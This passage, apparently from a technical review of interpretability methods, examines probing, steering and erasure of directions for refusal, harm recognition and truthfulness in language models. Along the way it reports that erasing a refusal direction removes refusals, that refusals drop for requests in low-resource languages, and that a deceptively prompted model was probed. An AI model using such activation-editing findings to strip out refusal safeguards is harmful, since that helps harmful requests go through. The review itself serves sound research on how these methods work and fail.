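| Benchmark format | A standard benchmark question | A user's request rewritten as a benchmark question |
| Casual format | A test in the form of a conversation | An ordinary chat message |

A probe that detects only format will give the same reading across each row. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the standard probes in this line of work mostly tracked format, but that training on pairs that separated format from purpose recovered a real signal about purpose. The same design would suit harmful requests. Adding Wang and colleagues' harmless versions to the training data would force a probe to rely on something other than the phrasing they share with the originals.

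When matched examples are hard to write, a text baseline shows how much the wording alone predicts. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, subject or expected difficulty. In predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was only 2.2 points, which is within the normal variation between test splits.

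Dates can't explain the probe's lead over the baseline in Kazei's data. Every refusal by Qwen3-1.7B was to a question about events after the model's training data ended, and these questions nearly always named a year, so a probe could have done well by reading dates. But among those questions alone, the probe's lead grew to 9.6 points.

Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can rule out only the cues that the baseline receives. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe at the first token of a model's reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.840 to 0.948, and that text-only controls did far worse. One of those controls used only the first generated token. The probe's advantage over that control shows that this token alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy, but the user's request might.

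Researchers also tend to choose the probe's best layer from dozens, which can give the probe a small lead by luck. *Why2Speak* avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

A text baseline can't rule out that a probe is reading upcoming words, because those words aren't in the prompt. Kazei's Qwen probe beat the baselines comfortably, yet its direction promoted the opening "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei forced the model to begin with those words, without changing any activation, about a third of the replies that had been wrong became refusals, about the same share as when steering along the probe's direction. The probe had found something in the model that the question's text didn't reveal, but it may have been little more than which word the model would write first.

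Researchers therefore also need to test a rival target at the same position. For tool use, they could take agents that consider several tools in their reasoning and record the activation just before the text names a tool that the agent doesn't go on to call. One probe would predict the tool about to be named, and another the tool eventually called. If only the first succeeded, a high score just before an actual call would be poor evidence that the agent had decided earlier.

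Even guessing may be the wrong chance level for a test like this, because models often discuss options in a regular order. When Han and colleagues shuffled the labels for the next option in one reasoning model, the probe still scored 42.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing evenly among three options. They did not count the result from this model as evidence, even though the probe trained on the real labels had scored 79.4%.

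## Whether steering shows that the model uses what the probe reads

Even a probe that relies on no surface cues may find information that the model never uses. One way to test this is to add the probe's direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But the model may use the information even if its behaviour stays the same, and may not use it even if its behaviour changes. One reason is that the direction that best predicts a property is usually not the direction along which activations vary with that property.

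### Why the best probe points away from the class difference

Suppose an activation contained only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. For requests the model answers, both average 0. For requests it refuses, h₁ averages 1 and h₂ still averages 0. The mean difference is Δμ = (1, 0), and h₂ alone is useless for predicting refusal. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so when h₁ is unusually high for its class, h₂ usually is too.

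A probe with weights w produces the reading w · h. The average readings of the two classes are w · Δμ apart, and within a class the readings have variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the spread, so we want the w that maximises

(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

At the maximum, Σw is proportional to Δμ, which gives a direction called the discriminant:

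w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the example, Σ has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), each divided by 0.19. Multiplying the inverse by Δμ = (1, 0) gives its first column, so w is proportional to (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from Δμ.

The second number helps because it measures noise that also affects the first. Someone recording a speech on a busy street could similarly use a second microphone that picks up only the traffic, and subtract its signal from the first. Here the subtraction leaves the gap between the classes at 1 but cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19. If the readings in each class follow a normal distribution, then

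AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Reading direction | Gap between classes | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Discriminant, (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95 because the probe uses a number on which the classes don't differ. With enough data from normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix, logistic regression finds the same direction. The 63-degree angle that Kazei measured between a logistic regression probe and the mean difference is therefore unsurprising.

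*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the general problem for brain recordings. It distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, which shows where in the data the signal appears. In one of its examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the channel that has that information. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. In the example above, Σw is proportional to (0.19, 0), which again points along Δμ.

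Now suppose the model's later layers use h₁ to determine whether to refuse and ignore h₂. Adding a vector of length 1 along Δμ raises h₁ by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along w raises h₁ by only 0.74 and also lowers h₂, which has no effect on refusal. The model uses h₁ just as much in both cases, but steering along the probe's direction makes h₁ look less important.

Many different edits move the reading by the same amount, so fixing that amount doesn't solve the problem. Adding (1, 0) raises the reading, w · h, by 1, and so does adding (0.55, −0.50), but the first edit raises h₁ almost twice as much as the second.

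Erasure has a similar weakness. If a researcher removes the component along w, 45% of the class difference in h₁ is left, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.63. The model might keep refusing because of what remains. Removing the component along Δμ would leave only h₂, which carries no information about the class.

### Steering with directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in three real models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a family of directions,

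w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction becomes the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the covariance counts for more. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives (2, −0.9), which is 24 degrees from Δμ. The researchers had fewer examples than an activation has numbers, so their Σ had no inverse and they couldn't compute the exact discriminant. They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance.

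Steering harder along any direction also changes more of the model's other behaviour, so a direction could appear effective just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount.

The probes had to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. The researchers measured steering by how much it changed the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones.

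The best probes had λ near τ and AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect.

| Property and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
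| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For truthfulness in Llama, a direction close to the best probe had about a fifth of the mean difference's effect. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best reading directions were in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. This count includes any ties, but the pattern is very consistent.

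Much of this follows from geometry. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference, Δμ, matters. Near the best probe, the cosine of the angle with Δμ was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along Δμ. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicts 0.38 of Δμ's effect at λ = τ and 0.74 at λ = 10τ, which matches the measured value. Across the whole family of directions, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. A probe's direction may therefore steer weakly only because of its angle with Δμ, so weak steering is poor evidence that the model ignores the property.

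How the directions compare depends on the texts. For sentiment, intermediate directions steered better than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering used the same texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference when the texts matched, mainly because matching them made the mean difference much weaker. Even in that test, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

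### Detecting invented places without refusing to describe them

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a case where the mean difference itself steers in the wrong direction. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.0. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

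The mean difference between the two kinds of question also detected the inventions perfectly. If detecting an invention led the model to refuse, adding this difference should have produced more refusals, but it produced fewer. The researchers built a second detector from the model's output weights by taking the directions that promote cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting those that promote confident ones such as "The". Adding the resulting direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

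Galeone and colleagues conclude that detecting and acting are separate in the model. But they used the mean difference between invented and real things, not between refusals and answers. Gemma mostly makes up answers about invented things, so pushing an activation further towards "invented" needn't produce a refusal even if the model uses that information. The model might, for example, use it to choose a plausible-sounding name. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, by contrast, the labels matched the behaviour they tried to change.

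The perfect score may partly reflect the fact that "Norlandia" is an unfamiliar string. The size of the name's input embedding, which the model looks up before any other computation, identified invented names with 83% accuracy. The researchers reply that one of the model's attention heads also separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model registers degrees of familiarity.

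Output format gave a very different result. When Gemma writes JSON, a data format, it normally wraps it in a code block that begins with three backticks. The researchers subtracted the output direction for the backticks from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated runs with a code block from runs without one. Adding it removed the code block from every reply, which none of 100 random directions did. One direction could both detect and control the behaviour, although the behaviour was little more than a choice of first token.

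### Why the angle doesn't predict whether steering works

These two cases suggest that a researcher might be able to steer with the probe, without searching for a better direction, if the detecting and controlling directions are close together. For invented things, the cosine between the output-weight detector and a direction for refusal was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. For the mean difference it was −0.06. Both are larger in size than the 0.02 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, but far from the 1 that would mean full alignment.

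Galeone and colleagues tested this shortcut and rejected it. The cosine for output format was 1 only because they had used the same vector to detect the format and to control it. When they built a second format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the control vector, as was also the case for invented things. The angle was therefore about the same for a behaviour they could steer easily and one they couldn't.

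Many directions can also separate the same classes in a large space, as the discriminant and the mean difference do in the two-number example. There is therefore no single detecting direction whose angle could matter. The two detectors of invented things were 83 degrees apart, yet both had AUROCs close to 1.

A third problem is that an MLP can read information along one direction and write its output along another at any angle to it, even a perpendicular one. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about invented things but answered questions about real ones, so information about whether a thing was real must have influenced its refusals, even though the cosine between its detector and its refusal direction was only 0.20.

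The researchers instead propose a functional test, which checks whether the direction that controls the behaviour also detects it. The format direction passed, with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction detected inventions with an AUROC of only about 0.7. But the evidence that the refusal direction is the better control is weak. In a test on 20 questions about invented things, the output-weight detector raised refusals from 60% to 85%, and the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%, a difference of one reply.

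### Splitting a truth probe into features

Steering tests a whole direction at once. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes an attempt to find which parts of a probe's direction matter, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a long list of directions, called features, while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

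Each d is the direction of a feature and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is usually zero. A probe's reading then splits into contributions from the features,

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + f₃(w · d₃) + …

The researchers instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and used a truth probe on it. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features once by how closely each aligned with the probe, |w · d|, and once by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True". The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Chance would give less than one, so the overlap is real but small.

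They then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally large group that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it hadn't simply broken down.

The difference shrank when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The effect also depended on the size of the group. It rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with 126 because the last features pushed the answer the other way.

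Another comparison, with 16 features in each group, shows how each removal affected the probe as well as the answers.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the reading, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Those to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
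| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the shared features changed more answers than removing the closely aligned ones, but it barely moved the probe's reading. Removing a feature removes its whole direction, including the parts that the probe doesn't read, and those parts probably account for many of the changed answers. Crediting the full 27% to what the probe reads would therefore be a mistake.

The first row is better evidence for the probe. When the researchers accounted for how active each feature was, they found 16 that supplied much of the reading and also had the largest effect on the answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, almost the same share. The model seems to use some of what this probe reads, but ranking features by their alignment with the probe is a poor way to identify which parts.

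The flips also don't show that the probe found a decision to deceive. Removing the features made the model more likely to answer "False", but not more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Edits that remove too little or too much

Harding considered a causal test fair only if the edit removed the property in every usable form and left other properties alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the first condition into a score called completeness and the second into one called selectivity.

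They tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy". They edited BERT's activation either to erase the information that the subject was singular or to switch it to plural. They then used separately trained probes to check whether the edit had worked and whether the activation still correctly showed that "keys" was plural.

For a switch from singular to plural, completeness is simply the probability that the checking probe gives to "plural" afterwards. For an erasure, the ideal result is 50% for each, and

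completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the probability of "singular". If the checking probe still gives 80% to "singular", completeness is only 0.4. The table gives the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best overall setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Erasure of a small set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 |
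| Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Non-linear switch (best of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Repeated erasure, the technique used in amnesic probing, scored only 0.33. After the edit, the checking probe still assigned one of the two options an average probability of about 83%. The linear switch, which used the same classifiers, scored 1.00. Methods with higher overall scores also tended to damage BERT's choice of verb more.

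Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure itself is the problem. Switching "boy" to "boys" produces an activation that corresponds to a real sentence, but erasing number does not, because every English noun is singular or plural. A checking probe trained only on real sentences may therefore give confident but meaningless readings of erased activations. If so, the low scores reflect the limits of the checking probes as much as the effects of erasure.

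Neither score rules out all side effects. A selectivity of 0.72 means the edit still disturbed information about the nearby noun, and the researchers checked no other properties. Non-linear switches were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and the linear switch was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, so a single test at one layer is weak evidence for or against the model using what the probe reads.

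Erasure has the same problem when used to study refusal. A request that is neither harmful nor harmless is hard to imagine, so we may learn little about how a model handles real requests from its response to an activation with no information about harm. Replacing the activation with one from a closely matched harmless request avoids this problem.

### Activations that no input would produce

Steering can also move activations out of their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every number comes from a real activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, with one at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

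In experiments on language models, patching along a mean difference, rebuilding activations with sparse autoencoders and patching along optimised directions all produced activations outside the natural distribution. This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but if it triggers computations that normal inputs never trigger, the model may give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how it usually works. Steering at 12 times the natural gap, as in the tool-call experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues, makes this problem much more likely. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie.

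Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of a misleading success. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The signal travels through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant: it is always 0, but would affect the output if it weren't. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activation from x = 5 only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch does this by making h₂ nonzero and leaves h₃ unchanged, even though the result makes it look as if the patched direction carries the signal.

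They found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They patched one optimised direction in an MLP layer to make the names appear in the other order, which removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. If the layer normally passed on the order of the names, replacing all of it should have had at least some of the same effect.

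Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. One test for the illusion removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the next step and checks whether patching along the rest still works. This test can't reliably identify wrong directions, because it rejects the direction along h₃ alone, which everyone agrees is the right one in the three-value network. Patching along that direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the part that affects the output gives 1.8.

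Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components usually contribute to the prediction, so a component is important if patching it removes half the model's preference for a name, even if the predicted name rarely changes. Wu and colleagues' objection defeats that particular test, but it doesn't explain why one direction has an effect that the whole layer lacks. The layer may contain two parts that normally cancel out, but even then the layer makes no net contribution to the model's usual answer.

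Most of the steering experiments on refusal and tool use change the full activation that passes between layers, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. In their GPT-2 experiment, intervening along a direction in this activation changed the name in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after they removed the ignored part of that direction.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers could spot misleading successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activity in later layers. By turning the pathways off again, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions had depended on them.

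An intervention's distance from natural activations was a poor sign that its success was misleading. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two common distance measures identified misleading successes with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones. Forcing the later layers back into their normal range and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked much better. This method had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their normal range, but it often failed when only the combination of units was unusual.

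The method of choosing a direction also mattered. When Liu and Chen optimised a direction to produce the desired answer, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on hidden pathways that left visible traces in individual units. A mean difference is less prone to this because it isn't chosen for its effect on the output, but pushing too far along natural directions still triggered some of the planted pathways.

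In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers forced the search to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. Misleading successes therefore seem rare in ordinary use, as far as this check can detect them.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Steering and erasure also test different things. Adding a direction tests whether a state is sufficient for an action, meaning that putting the model in that state brings the action about. Erasing a direction tests whether the state is necessary, meaning that the action wouldn't have happened without it.

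A state can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request is harmful or asks for someone's private data. Adding a direction for harm would make it refuse a request for a cake recipe, so harm is sufficient for refusal. But if a harmful request also asks for private data, erasing that direction wouldn't stop the refusal. Now suppose the model refuses only when a request is harmful and the user hasn't given a professional reason. Erasing the direction would stop the refusals, so harm is necessary, but adding it when a doctor has given such a reason might have no effect.

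| Result | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction produces the action | The state is sufficient in that setting | The push is unnaturally strong, affects other properties or wakes a dormant pathway |
| Adding it does nothing | The state is not sufficient | The direction lies at a large angle to the one the model uses |
| Erasing it stops the action | The state is necessary in that setting | The edit damages other information |
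| Erasing it does nothing | The state is not necessary | The edit is incomplete, or another component takes over |

The setting matters because some actions are easy to change. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards saying that they didn't know the answer to a trivia question. Steering raised the share of "don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points for wrong answers that a model gave only occasionally, but by only 2 to 5 points for those it gave in nearly every sample. A random direction also affected the occasional errors, though much less. A high flip rate may therefore mean that the researchers tested many decisions that even a minor influence could change.

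Gong and colleagues tested both properties by changing a single activation by an amount that occurs naturally. Their vector could trigger tool calls when added and stop them when subtracted. Together, these results are much harder to explain away than triggering calls alone. Adding the vector could work by activating a dormant pathway, but that wouldn't explain why subtracting it stops calls the model would normally make. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, which makes it less likely that subtracting the vector stopped the calls by damaging something else.

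A negative result from erasure is harder to interpret, because models can have backups. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on components that normally do little but become active when researchers disable another component. The output then stays much the same, even though it depended on the disabled component in the normal run. Monkeys' brains seem to compensate in a similar way when researchers silence an area involved in the monkeys' choices.

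A refusal can come about through a state even if the model would have refused without it, because a backup would have taken over. Suppose a company's manager signs every order, and a deputy signs only if the manager is away. Removing the manager wouldn't stop the orders, but the manager still authorised yesterday's. So a state can be the model's decision without being necessary for the action, though necessity is good evidence that the action came about through the state.

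A researcher can detect such a dependence by erasing the state while holding the possible backups at their values from the normal run. If the refusal disappears, it depended on the state. But this method combines an erased state with later activity that would never normally accompany it, so the model may again be in a condition that no real request would produce.

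## Whether recognising harm amounts to deciding to refuse

Recognising that a request is harmful can lead a model to refuse it, but is not itself the decision to refuse. Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, and these cases show whether a probe reading follows the recognition of harm or the decision to refuse.

When a probe flags a harmful request that the model went on to answer, the reading shows that harm was decodable. Saying that the model knew the request was harmful and answered anyway is a stronger claim, because it implies that the model itself formed that judgement and then failed to act on it.

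### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the prompt. These are different tokens because chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the start of the model's turn. The model has processed the whole request by both points, but it computes the first word of its reply only at the last token of the prompt.

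One study of chat models from the Llama and Qwen families compared activations at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. At each position, it used two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and checked which group the exceptions lay closer to. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of exception lay closer to the opposite group. The activations therefore seem to group by harm at the end of the request and by whether the model refuses at the end of the prompt.

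A much larger study found a similar pattern in models whose refusals had weakened. Developers often train a chat model further on harmless data, which can make it refuse less as a side effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted probes for harm on eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 further-trained versions. Applied at the end of the request, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

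At the end of the prompt, the readings for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones. The gap between the two, measured relative to their spread, typically fell to 38% of its original size where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where refusal had held up. The gap was smaller in models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Some of this loss is unrelated to harm, because a probe for request length also got worse at this position. But that probe's gap differed less between the two cases, falling to 58% where refusal had weakened and 72% where it had held up.

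### The inversion test

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. A harmful request that the model answers might lie near harmless ones because the model mistook it for harmless. Ordinary steering can't rule this out, since adding either a harm direction or a refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words.

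They computed the harm direction as a mean difference at the end of the request and took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. They then turned each request into a question about harm. For a user who wants to make a cake, for example, they asked the model whether this could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, "Certainly" might begin a helpful reply and "No" a refusal, but here a model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly".

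Zhao and colleagues give these two examples of what steering does to the answer.

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harm direction makes the model treat the cake as dangerous, and the instructions call for "Certainly" in that case. Adding the refusal direction instead makes words that express refusal more likely, including "No". The two directions therefore lead to opposite answers about the cake, even though either one makes a model refuse in an ordinary chat.

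The result for the harm direction is strong evidence that this direction affects something closer to the model's judgement of the request, because a direction that only promoted the wording of refusals would have pushed the model towards "No".

The test shows much less about refusal. The model already answered "No" about the cake, so a push towards "No" could hide a change in its judgement. Taken literally, the steered answer about the bomb is a changed judgement, because it denies that a bomb could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues' explanation fits both answers, but if the direction forces the word "No", the answers no longer show what the model judged. A fairer test would use neutral answers such as "A" and "B" and swap their meanings halfway through.

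In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader made the related objection that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly, and expected mixed replies if the prompt didn't force a choice between two words. If the direction does work shallowly, a probe reading at the end of the prompt may largely track the words the model is about to write.

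Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared a direction for refusing with a direction for moral disapproval, both taken from the same token shortly before the reply. The cosine between them was 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the two are separate. The evidence is weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine was 0.32.

Another experiment by Reblitz-Richardson gives better evidence that refusal can change while judgement barely changes. Erasing the refusal direction in OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 25% to zero, but its score for judging right and wrong changed by only 0.02. Reblitz-Richardson also patched moral information between matched requests. Patching more directions changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single direction for harm could produce. Refusal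 in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm rather than on everything the model represents about right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals drew on broader moral content.

### Harmful requests in other languages

Chat models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little text online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same requests translated into 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most online text and 43.9% in the six with the least. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in those six, so they weren't refusing at random.

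The researchers computed a direction from the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. Erasing this direction cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and below 15% in the other two models. The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, mostly with AUROCs above 0.85, even in some languages where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests.

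But the readings for harmful requests were also lower in low-resource languages, and AUROC doesn't reflect such a shift as long as harmful requests still score above harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever the reading exceeds 6. In English, harmful requests score between 8 and 10 and harmless ones between 0 and 2. In another language, harmless requests score the same, but harmful ones score only between 3 and 5. The AUROC is 1 in both languages, yet the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in the other language. In this case, the model doesn't refuse because the signal of harm is too weak to trigger a refusal, not because it fully recognised the harm and then failed to act.

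The steering results support this explanation for some of the failures. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though more of it had to be added for low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, and added the direction only when the classifier flagged a request. The model refused more harmful requests, up to 67.2%, but also more harmless ones, up to 12.7%.

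The failures that remained differed between models. In Gemma-2-9B, 94% of them were requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had flagged 68% of them, and the model still didn't refuse after the researchers added the direction. Qwen's failures are therefore better candidates for cases where a model recognised harm but didn't act on it, whereas most of Gemma's could be failures to recognise harm.

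### Hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked it to identify clinical hazards and recommend what to do. Physicians had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard. A probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The researchers describe this apparently large difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

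The difference between the 45.1% and the AUROC means little, because 45.1% is a share of hazards caught, while an AUROC measures how well scores rank hazardous cases above safe ones. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model classified 70% correctly.

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers scored the replies. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted any reply without one as a miss, even if it advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the share of hazards caught to 72.9%. The original phrases were also all about getting medical attention, usually urgently, but 21 of the hazards were about privacy, and a sensible reply to those might not mention a doctor.

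The probe may also have relied heavily on wording. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before most of the model's computation. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A classifier that recognised only this difference in source would have an AUROC of 0.83, and particular words could account for much of the probe's remaining performance. Basu and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could do from the text alone.

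They also tried to correct the misses by changing the models' internal computations. One method used Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can turn up or down. The others edited Qwen's activations, either by setting features from a sparse autoencoder or by steering along the mean difference between activations for hazards the model had caught and those it had missed.

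| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 autoencoder features set to typical values for caught hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
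| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

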